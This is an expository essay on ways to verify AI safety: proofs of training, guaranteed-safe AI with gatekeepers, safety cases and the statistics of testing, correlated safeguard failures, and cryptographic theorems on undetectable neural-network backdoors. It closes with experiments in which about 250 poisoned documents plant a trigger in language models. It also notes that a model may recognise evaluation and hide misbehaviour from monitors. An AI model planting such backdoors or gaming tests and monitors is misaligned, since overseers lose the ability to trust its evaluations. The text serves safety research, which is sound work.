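Some of the larger figures in this field are for different tasks. Liang and colleagues' own system handles the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model in 131 seconds, but it proves only the finished model's score on an auditor's test. The auditor picks the test after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer cannot tune the model to it, but the test still has the same blind spots as the bank's 3,000 applications. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework designed for models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Its proofs establish which model produced an answer, but not how the model was trained.

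Even a complete proof of training would establish only that the firm followed the agreed procedure. That is enough for differential privacy, because the guarantee comes from the procedure. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves the noise was added correctly for models of up to 11.2 million weights. A proof of training also helps against backdoors that depend on rigged randomness or undeclared data, but the agreed data may itself be poisoned. It does not show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because honest training on honest data can produce one. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the approach suits a customer buying only computing power. A customer who also relies on the firm to choose the data and the method has no agreed procedure to check against, and most buyers of large models are in that position.

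### Checking actions instead of weights

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose leaving the model opaque and checking what it does. Their design has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. In a power grid, for example, the specification might be that no line ever carries more than its rated load, and the world model would contain the equations for the flow of current and limits on how fast demand can change. The AI proposes a switching plan along with a proof that the plan is safe for every pattern of demand the world model allows. A simple program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and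 blocks any plan that lacks a valid one.

The paper ranks each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from black-box simulators learned from data, through causal models that experts have audited, to models proved to be faithful simplifications of physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Strong guarantees need a verifier near the top of the scale, one that at least bounds how much it has left unchecked.

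The main objection is that a proof about a model of the world guarantees nothing where that model is wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its software was free of certain internal faults, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect code would leave four fifths of the risk in place. Biological systems are even harder to model. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 simulated minutes, whereas a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that it matches reality closely enough.

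Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own chance of being wrong. If that chance is at most ε per step (here an error rate, unrelated to privacy), a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a thousand steps, that is at least 99.9% if ε is one in a million, and at least 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The arithmetic is sound, but it requires a value for ε. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods that learn a world model and measure its error. Such measurements depend on observation, so part of the guarantee rests on the kind of evidence that the proof was supposed to improve on. Yu (2026) also argues in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate prediction is not enough, since mistakes in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

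Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, gives a better reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model does not have to be exact as long as every statement in it is true. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true and useful without predicting the temperature. Likewise, showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to rule out infection without simulating a whole body, though this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. A monitor can compare the world model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. The proof then only has to show that, over the next few steps, the AI's plan keeps the system in a state from which the backup can recover.

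Hatfield-Dodds answered that the claim to have useful models of this cautious kind is "risible", and that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The second point seems mistaken, because the guarantee is conditional on the world model and the monitor checks that condition, although it can catch only errors that show up before the damage is done. The first point is harder to dismiss, because the claim that a model errs only on the safe side is itself a claim about the world, and it is much easier to support for electric circuits than for cells or people. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, would avoid having to model biology by making a DNA synthesis machine produce only sequences on an approved list. Engineers can hope to prove that the machine does this, and the experts who draw up the list take responsibility for whether the sequences are safe.

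Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. Ammann also largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. Guaranteed safe AI therefore offers no proof that a model is free of backdoors or dangerous knowledge, but it is meant to make those properties matter less where the model can act only through a gatekeeper. This excludes models that anyone can download, since they have no gatekeeper.

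### What cheap proofs change

Direct verification of neural networks has progressed but is still far from handling a leading language model. A more promising approach for control systems uses *neural certificates*. To prove that a controller brings a machine safely to rest, engineers look for a quantity that falls at every step, as a swinging pendulum's energy does with friction. Finding one by hand is often infeasible, but a second neural network can learn a candidate, and a small trusted program then checks that it always falls. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes this as a way to certify power-grid controllers for which an ordinary proof may be infeasible.

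The same division of labour applies to proofs in general. An AI can search for a proof by any means, and nobody has to trust it, because a small checker called a *kernel* accepts only valid steps. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has reorganised its programme on guaranteed safe AI around this approach. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that in November 2025 the agency dropped plans to train specialised AI for the work because it expected fast-improving general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved the £18 million meant for that training into tools for writing and checking proofs.

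Dickson had predicted that AI would help much more with proving than with modelling the world or stating what counts as safe. Ammann partly concedes this in a 2026 plan, arguing that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. Even a flawless proof is worthless if the specification is wrong, and as proving gets easier, more such proofs can be produced. The programme has therefore started with cybersecurity, where the specification is often feasible to write. An earlier American project put a formally verified operating-system kernel on a crewed helicopter, where it withstood sustained attacks by professional testers.

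## The case for measured risk instead of guarantees

Formally verified software like the helicopter's is rare. Engineers usually have no proof that a complex machine is safe, and regulators license nuclear plants although every plant carries some risk of a radioactive leak. Many people who work on AI safety think models should be treated the same way, with the developer estimating the risk, documenting the evidence and letting outsiders check it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, Anthropic writes that it "cannot make guarantees" where attackers keep adapting or where models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely.

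### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Engineers first list the *hazards*, or possible sources of harm, and estimate the risk from each one, meaning how likely and how severe the harm would be. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, and record the *residual risk*. Someone responsible for the system then either accepts that risk or pays for more safeguards. British regulators expect it to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop reducing it only when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

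Feakins and colleagues sketch how this could work for a model that can provide dangerous information about biological weapons. The information comes from the training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant text. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, finds that this works imperfectly, adds a second kind of safety training, and documents the dangerous requests the model still answers, without ever claiming to have removed the capability.

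The paper also criticises most existing safety cases for AI. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly rests largely on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only a small part of it. Safety cases for AI often rely mainly on tests of a finished model that found nothing dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

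### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same mix that users send. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So, with 95% confidence:

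> If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A million clean tests show a failure rate below about 3 in a million. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm and on how heavily people use the model. A service that answers a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. Getting the limit down to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests, and someone would have to judge every answer. European data protection authorities also consider likelihood when they ask whether the chance of extracting personal data from a model is insignificant.

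Passing every test still doesn't rule out a backdoor like the one in the bank's loan classifier. If a random input hits the trigger with probability 2^−64, or about one in 18 billion billion, a million tests have roughly a 5 in 100 trillion chance of finding it. The low failure rate would be accurate for ordinary users, who at a billion requests a day would hit the trigger by accident about once in 50 million years, but not for whoever planted the backdoor, who can hit it on the first try.

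### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation ran into the limits of testing decades ago. US regulators require that catastrophic failures in an airliner's critical systems occur less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

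Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test whether a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

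Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours, but after 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of lasting another billion is about one in a million.

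Finding and fixing faults helps less and less over time, because the common faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing the testing nearly twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to build up again through further use.

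AI developers have one advantage in that they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli found that testing can establish very high reliability for a system that gets few inputs in use but can be tested quickly. For a system that gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. A popular chatbot, by contrast, gets a huge number of inputs, and its answers take time to judge.

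Aviation dealt with the problem by excluding software faults from the billion-hour requirement. The committee behind DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, considered numerical limits on software errors but concluded that no available method gave figures it could trust, so the standard gives guidance on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. They accepted that extremely reliable software exists, but argued that nobody can know a product has reached that level until it has been in use for a very long time. AI developers replace their models too often for any of them to be in use that long.

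British nuclear regulators found a better solution than requiring guarantees. Their guidelines did not let a safety case assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the software seemed. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support that figure, and the rest of the plant's safety has to come from separate equipment. A similar cap would suit AI because it would stop developers from claiming that a model behaves more reliably than their tests can show.

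### When an adversary chooses the inputs

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate from one environment to the other. The problem is much worse with an attacker, who searches for inputs on which the system fails. A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs can bound the risk of accidents, but it is very little help in estimating the risk from attacks. If one request in a billion gets a model to give weapon instructions, almost no ordinary user will see them, but an attacker has to find that request only once.

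Tests can also be unrepresentative because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated, as Anthropic warns on its research blog. The company's August 2026 risk report relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to be able to hide misbehaviour from its monitoring. Without that claim, the absence of detected misbehaviour would be much weaker evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest handling such doubts cautiously, by assuming that the system fails whenever the assumption behind the tests is false. Suppose a developer has run a million tests without a failure but thinks there is a 1% chance that the tests don't represent real use. The chance of failure on the next request is then at most 1% plus 3 in a million. Almost all of that comes from doubt about the assumption, which another billion tests of the same kind would not reduce.

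### Pricing the attack

Defenders of measured risk can reply that testers can measure how much time, skill and money an attacker needs to find an input that fails, instead of counting such inputs. Anthropic's policy calls for a strong case that safeguards are hard to get around "reliably, sustainably". The company's evidence comes partly from *red-teaming*, in which testers play the attacker, and from paying outsiders who report successful attacks. It also wants its internal red team to become better at finding attacks than all the participants in its reward programmes combined.

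The 3/n rule also applies here. If skilled testers spend 3,000 hours without a success, we can be 95% confident that similar attackers would need more than 1,000 hours per success on average, provided that the chance of success stays constant over time. This bound is useful because most people who casually try to misuse a model will give up much sooner.

An estimate of how hard a model is to attack applies only to attackers like the testers. Real attackers may be more skilled or have an AI do the searching, and once someone publishes a successful attack, others can copy it with almost no effort. Someone who planted a backdoor needs almost no effort from the start. With an open-weight model, an attacker can also restore a capability by paying for further training instead of searching for a clever prompt. These estimates therefore work best for a model that stays on the developer's servers,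 where the developer can spot new attacks and make the model harder to attack again.

### Combining safeguards

Another reply is to use several safeguards. A developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users send, and check the answers before they go out. If each safeguard misses 1% of harmful requests, and the misses are independent, one harmful request in a million gets past all three.

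The problem is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that 2% of harmful requests are hard to recognise, perhaps because they are in code, and that each safeguard misses half of these and catches all the others. Each safeguard still misses 1% of harmful requests overall. But a hard request has a one-in-eight chance of getting past all three, so one harmful request in 400 gets through. An attacker who sends only hard requests will need eight attempts on average to succeed.

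Software engineers found correlated failures when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a majority vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs, with one run a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as one in a hundred. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

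Testing can reveal that safeguards fail together, but it cannot rule out rare joint failures. If two safeguards each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not show it, and the estimate that assumed independence would be a thousand times too optimistic.

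Safeguards that look separate can also fail together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. A single setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the missed conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 flagged ones that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

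### How much confidence an estimate deserves

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk from its models as "very low" while this gap was open, because the company had not considered the feedback platforms. It now says the February risk was "low". The mistake was a hazard missing from the list, which more tests of the models would not have caught. Anthropic also says the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely. Supporters of safety cases can fairly point out that a written estimate gave the company something specific to correct.

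Outside reviewers can find weak reasoning too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the part of the February report on models that might automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Given only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but it accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

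Ratings such as "low" and "very low" are also hard to test because they have no numbers attached. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted the rating to reflect its uncertainty.

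*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating confidence in a safety case as a probability. This would help developers see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work. If a case depends on ten claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the total doubt could be as high as 50%. The total is lower if the doubts overlap, but someone has to show that they do.

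A probability still doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues note that if the possible harm is human extinction, its severity seems infinite, so multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives no usable result. They suggest using the "reasonably practicable" rule instead, but someone must then judge which costs are disproportionate, and a developer has an interest in that judgment. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the definition of acceptable risks among the gaps in Britain's regulation of AI.

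## Whether a backdoor can be hidden from an inspector who sees every weight

The bank that buys a loan classifier can't find a backdoor by testing, but it has the weights and can search them for traces of tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for two kinds of small network, no one with realistic computing power can find a backdoor this way if certain well-studied problems are as hard as they seem. A proof from July 2026 extends the idea to some deep networks and to inspectors with unlimited computing power. Neither proof covers the kind of network used in today's language models.

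### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of making a classifier. One is the training procedure the customer asked for. The other is a dishonest procedure that produces a classifier together with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can take any input x and quickly compute an input x′, within a fixed distance of x, that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which procedure a classifier came from:

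> For every efficient test A, the difference between Pr[A(honest classifier) = 1] and Pr[A(backdoored classifier) = 1] is negligible.

A test is *efficient*, or runs in polynomial time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the size of the problem. A difference is *negligible* if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n, as 2^−n does. An inspector who receives one of the two classifiers at even odds can identify it with probability at most one half plus half the difference, which is barely better than chance when the difference is negligible.

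Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor must leave the classifier's accuracy practically unchanged, and ordinary data must hardly ever contain the trigger. Earlier researchers called a backdoor undetectable when the detectors available at the time missed it, which led to repeated improvements in both hiding and detection. The formal definition also covers detectors that nobody has invented yet. Its weakness is that "efficient" describes only how running time grows with n, so the theorems don't specify how long an inspector would need for a network of a particular size.

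### Inspectors who can only query the model

The result covers every classifier and every training procedure when the inspector has only black-box access. It assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Websites use them to store a scrambled version of a password instead of the password itself. This assumption is about as safe as an unproved one can be, because nearly all of modern cryptography depends on it.

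The proof uses *digital signatures*. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Anyone who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature, and an efficient method of forging signatures would break the one-way function behind them. Seeing other people's altered inputs doesn't help someone forge a new one, because a signature on one message is useless for another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*.

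An inspector who can read the weights still cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor. But the inspector may see that the classifier contains machinery for checking signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise. A bank that found this machinery would have reason to return the classifier, even without knowing how to trigger the backdoor.

### Inspectors who can read the weights

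The two white-box results are about networks with a single hidden layer. The first covers *random Fourier features*, a method in which the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and never changes them. Each hidden unit computes a cosine, and training sets only the weights that combine the units' outputs into an answer. The second covers a similar network of ReLU units. In both cases, the dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers. An inspector who sees the weights, the training data and even those random numbers still cannot tell whether the network has a backdoor.

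The proofs are *reductions*, which here show that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also decide whether a set of numbers is pure noise or contains a faint hidden pattern. An efficient translation T turns pure noise into a clean network and a patterned set into a backdoored one. Suppose a detector D answers "backdoored" for 60% of backdoored networks and 50% of clean ones. Applying T and then D, with "backdoored" read as "pattern", gives the answer "pattern" for 60% of patterned sets and 50% of pure-noise sets. If the pattern problem is hard, no efficient method can achieve such a gap, so no efficient D exists.

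For random Fourier features, the problem is *continuous learning with errors*. The solver receives many random points in d dimensions, each paired with a number between 0 and 1, and must tell whether the numbers are random or computed from a secret direction. The computation multiplies each point's distance along that direction by a large factor, keeps only the part after the decimal point and adds a little noise. With a factor of 110, a point 1.2345 units along the direction gives 135.795, which becomes 0.795 before the noise is added. A solver who knows the direction can see the rule at once, but the numbers look random to everyone else because a tiny error in the direction scrambles the decimals.

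The backdoor needs only a small change to the input, of size about d^ε for an input of d numbers and some small ε. Goldwasser and colleagues put the change needed to fool an ordinary classifier at about √d. When d is 10,000, √d is 100 and d^0.1 is about 2.5. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy, because the same change works on every input. If the bank saw one application before and after the change, it could recognise the change from then on, but so could any other customer who saw both versions.

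### Why the problems are thought to be hard

A *lattice* is the set of points reachable by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some starting vectors. For example, if the starting vectors are (5, 3) and (8, 5), five times the second minus eight times the first gives (0, 1), which is much shorter than either. Finding short vectors is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it for every lattice in many dimensions, even approximately. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient solver for continuous learning with errors would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for such problems on every lattice, including the hardest ones. The Fourier result therefore assumes that no efficient quantum algorithm solves both of two standard problems: estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector, and finding a full set of short independent vectors.

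The ReLU result rests on the hardness of *sparse principal component analysis*, or sparse PCA. The task is to decide, from measurements of thousands of quantities, whether a few of them vary together or every apparent pattern is due to chance. The hardness of sparse PCA follows from the *planted clique conjecture*. Suppose there are 10,000 people, any two of whom know each other with probability one half. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have about 21 members. Someone then secretly introduces 50 of the people to one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect such a group if its size grows more slowly than the square root of the number of people, which here is 100.

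Nobody has proved the planted clique conjecture, but there is considerable evidence for it. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), decades of effort have produced no efficient algorithm for cliques smaller than order √n, and mathematicians have proved that several broad families of algorithms fail at those sizes. Cryptographers still trust the conjecture enough to build on it. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases a public-key encryption system partly on a version that rules out even some algorithms slower than polynomial time.

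A proof that starts from the planted clique conjecture cannot show that detection takes exponential time, though. Checking every group of 22 people would expose the planted 50, since chance almost never produces a clique that large. There are about 10^67 groups of 22, but their number grows only like n^(log n), which is faster than polynomial and much slower than exponential.

### Deep networks and inspectors with unlimited computing power

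Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result for networks with many layers. Their backdoor has the opposite effect from the bank's. The key lets its owner change an input substantially while the output hardly moves. An altered document could then pass as the original in a system that compares documents by their outputs. The theorem applies to networks that satisfy three constraints:

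- The first layer compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number m, using random weights from a normal distribution that training never changes.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much. A "leaky" ReLU unit, which passes on a small fraction of a negative number, satisfies this. An ordinary ReLU unit does not, because it turns all negative numbers into zero and so can make different inputs identical.
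- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

None of these is far-fetched. Random compression, for example, is a standard way to shrink data while roughly preserving distances.

The theorem bounds the *total variation distance* between honest and backdoored networks, which is the largest difference, as defined earlier, that any test can achieve, however long it runs. The bound is of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. If the first layer has one output for every 100 inputs, m/n is 1/100 and the bound is about 0.1. An inspector with unlimited computing power and even starting odds would then be right at most about 55% of the time.

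Unlimited computing power doesn't help the inspector because clean networks contain the same weakness. A random compression of this kind almost always allows changes to the input that nearly cancel out, and an exhaustive search would find them in a clean network too. A dishonest trainer knows one of these changes from the start, but the weights contain almost no trace of that knowledge.

A difference of 0.1 is small but not negligible, since √(m/n) shrinks far too slowly. Reducing it to one in a million would take a layer with a trillion inputs for every output. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly exact, because a simple test achieves a difference of the same order. The test sums the squares of all the first-layer weights, and this total tends to be slightly lower in a backdoored network. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the total is about a million and varies by chance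 by about 1,400, while the backdoor lowers it by only about 100. The test is therefore right about 51% of the time, which is useless for judging one network. But if a firm put a separate backdoor in each of 2,000 networks it sold, an inspector who pooled all the totals could tell with about 94% accuracy whether the firm was cheating.

The cryptographic assumption serves a different purpose here than in the 2022 results. The backdoor stays hidden even if no computational problem is hard. Assuming lattice problems are hard only ensures that outsiders cannot efficiently find a change as good as the owner's.

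Bogdanov and colleagues measure this advantage as the *strength* of the backdoor. They take the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve and divide it by the difference the owner can achieve. A strength above one means the key gives the owner an advantage. The guaranteed strength grows like 2^(n/m), which is about 10^30 when m/n is 1/100, but the later layers greatly reduce it. A leaky ReLU with the common setting of 0.01 can reduce it by a factor of 100 per layer. With n = 10,000, m = 100 and constant factors ignored, the formula guarantees a strength of about ten million for a network of ten layers, but guarantees nothing for one of fourteen. The theorem allows deeper networks if the input size grows with the depth.

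By the same measure, the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 has a strength below one, meaning that an efficient outsider without the key can do better than the owner. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The backdoor is still undetectable, so honest networks of this type are just as easy to fool, because an attack that worked only on backdoored networks would be an efficient way to detect them. The bank's problem is therefore a fragile type of classifier rather than a dishonest supplier, and the bank could discover that fragility by attacking its own classifier. The finding does not apply to the signature backdoor, whose owner has an advantage that outsiders cannot match.

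An honest developer could also use the 2026 result to prove that it had trained a network, by planting a key and revealing it later. Checking the claim would take only two queries.

### The lattice results of 2026

If one of these premises turned out to be false, the consequences would differ from result to result.

| Result | Premise | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, black-box access (2022) | One-way functions exist | Outsiders might find inputs that trigger the backdoor |
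| Random Fourier features, white-box access (2022) | No efficient quantum algorithm solves both lattice problems on every lattice | The proof that the backdoor is hidden lapses |
| One-layer ReLU networks, white-box access (2022) | Sparse PCA is hard, which follows from the planted clique conjecture | The proof that the backdoor is hidden lapses |
| Deep networks, white-box access (2026) | Short lattice vectors are hard to find | The backdoor stays hidden, but outsiders might match its owner |

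Two rows depend on lattices, and on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), distinguishes structured from unstructured lattices. Structured lattices have a repeating algebraic pattern, absent from unstructured ones, that makes encryption faster but gives attackers something to exploit. Anthropic's main result is a quantum attack on certain problems about structured lattices that takes about n^(log n) steps.

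The attack does not refute the premises of the backdoor theorems, for two independent reasons. First, the premises require only that no efficient algorithm works on *every* lattice, and the attack is limited to structured lattices. Second, the attack's running time, n^(log n), is not polynomial. For n = 1,000 it is about 10^30, compared with 10^9 for n³ and 10^301 for 2^n. Anthropic found no better attack of any kind on the mainstream unstructured systems, and some of its other results strengthen their theoretical basis. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how extensively the model had searched, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they put in.

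NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. That is reassuring for users of encryption but has little bearing on backdoors. The main standards use structured lattices, and their security depends on how much computation an attack needs at particular sizes. CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions.

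Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. They could undermine a backdoor of the kind the black-box theorem describes if it used an affected signature scheme. The theorem would still hold, since it needs only one secure scheme, and one can be built from any one-way function.

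A result from October 2026 bears more directly on the lattice premises. A model at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a note that ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, uses the new method to derive attacks on structured lattice problems and extends them to unstructured ones. These attacks are slightly faster than exponential but still very far from polynomial, so they don't break the premises either. They are also impractical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the underlying algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one. If such attacks became much faster, they would first undermine a variant by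 Bogdanov and colleagues that compresses the whole input into a single number, because it assumes that lattice problems are hard even for some algorithms slower than polynomial time.

### What would settle the question for language models

None of these theorems shows that an ordinarily trained transformer contains a backdoor, or that a dishonest developer could plant one that no inspector of the weights could find. The black-box theorem does apply to a transformer used as a classifier, but the added machinery might be visible in the weights. The white-box theorems require the first layer to keep the weights the trainer initially drew, but training normally changes all of a transformer's weights many times. A pattern left by rigged initial weights might or might not survive this. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training, and the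 2026 theorem still assumes a frozen first layer.

The theorems also apply poorly to language. The owner of the 2026 backdoor has to add small whole numbers throughout the input, which makes sense for pixel brightness but not for words. Later work has used program obfuscation to cover some language models, but the obfuscation is far from practical. Other later work has reported results on pretrained image classifiers using weaker notions of undetectability.

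If the theorems' premises hold, no efficient method can find every backdoor in every neural network from its weights alone. A method that works for language models must therefore rely on a property that the networks in the proofs lack, perhaps the effect of training on every layer.

To extend the impossibility to language models, someone would have to specify a realistic training recipe that takes text as input and can change every weight, then give a dishonest version whose results no efficient test could tell from honest ones. They would also have to show that the key gives its owner a real advantage, since the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 met the definition without giving its owner any. A natural first step would be a proof for a one-layer network whose first layer is also trained.

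Showing that a backdoor cannot reliably be hidden would require a detector with a proven error rate. For example, it might pass at least 99% of honestly trained models and catch at least 99% of those in which some phrase of up to 20 tokens reliably triggers a specified behaviour. The proof would have to cover backdoors planted by developers who know how the detector works, so a record of catching known backdoors would not be enough.

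Real inspectors would still be worse off than those in the theorems. The definition assumes a known training procedure, which an inspector could run repeatedly to see what honestly trained networks look like. For a leading language model, often only the developer knows the full procedure, and one training run can take months. Even a proven detector would therefore be of limited use unless it could work from a single model or the developer disclosed enough about the training for an inspector to know what to expect from an honestly trained one.

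## Whether backdoors planted through training data can be found or removed

The theorems on undetectable backdoors assume that the attacker trains the model, or at least controls the random numbers used in training. Most people who might want to plant a backdoor have much less access. But a language model's training text comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish a page, so an outsider may be able to add a few examples to the data.

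### How few documents an attacker needs

Earlier experiments assumed that such an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attack's success depends on that share or only on the number of poisoned documents. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, but used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at every size. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

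The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The lower bound for poisoned averages depends on the attacker's share of the data, so it is close to zero here and does not indicate that the attack would work.

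Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data contained 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

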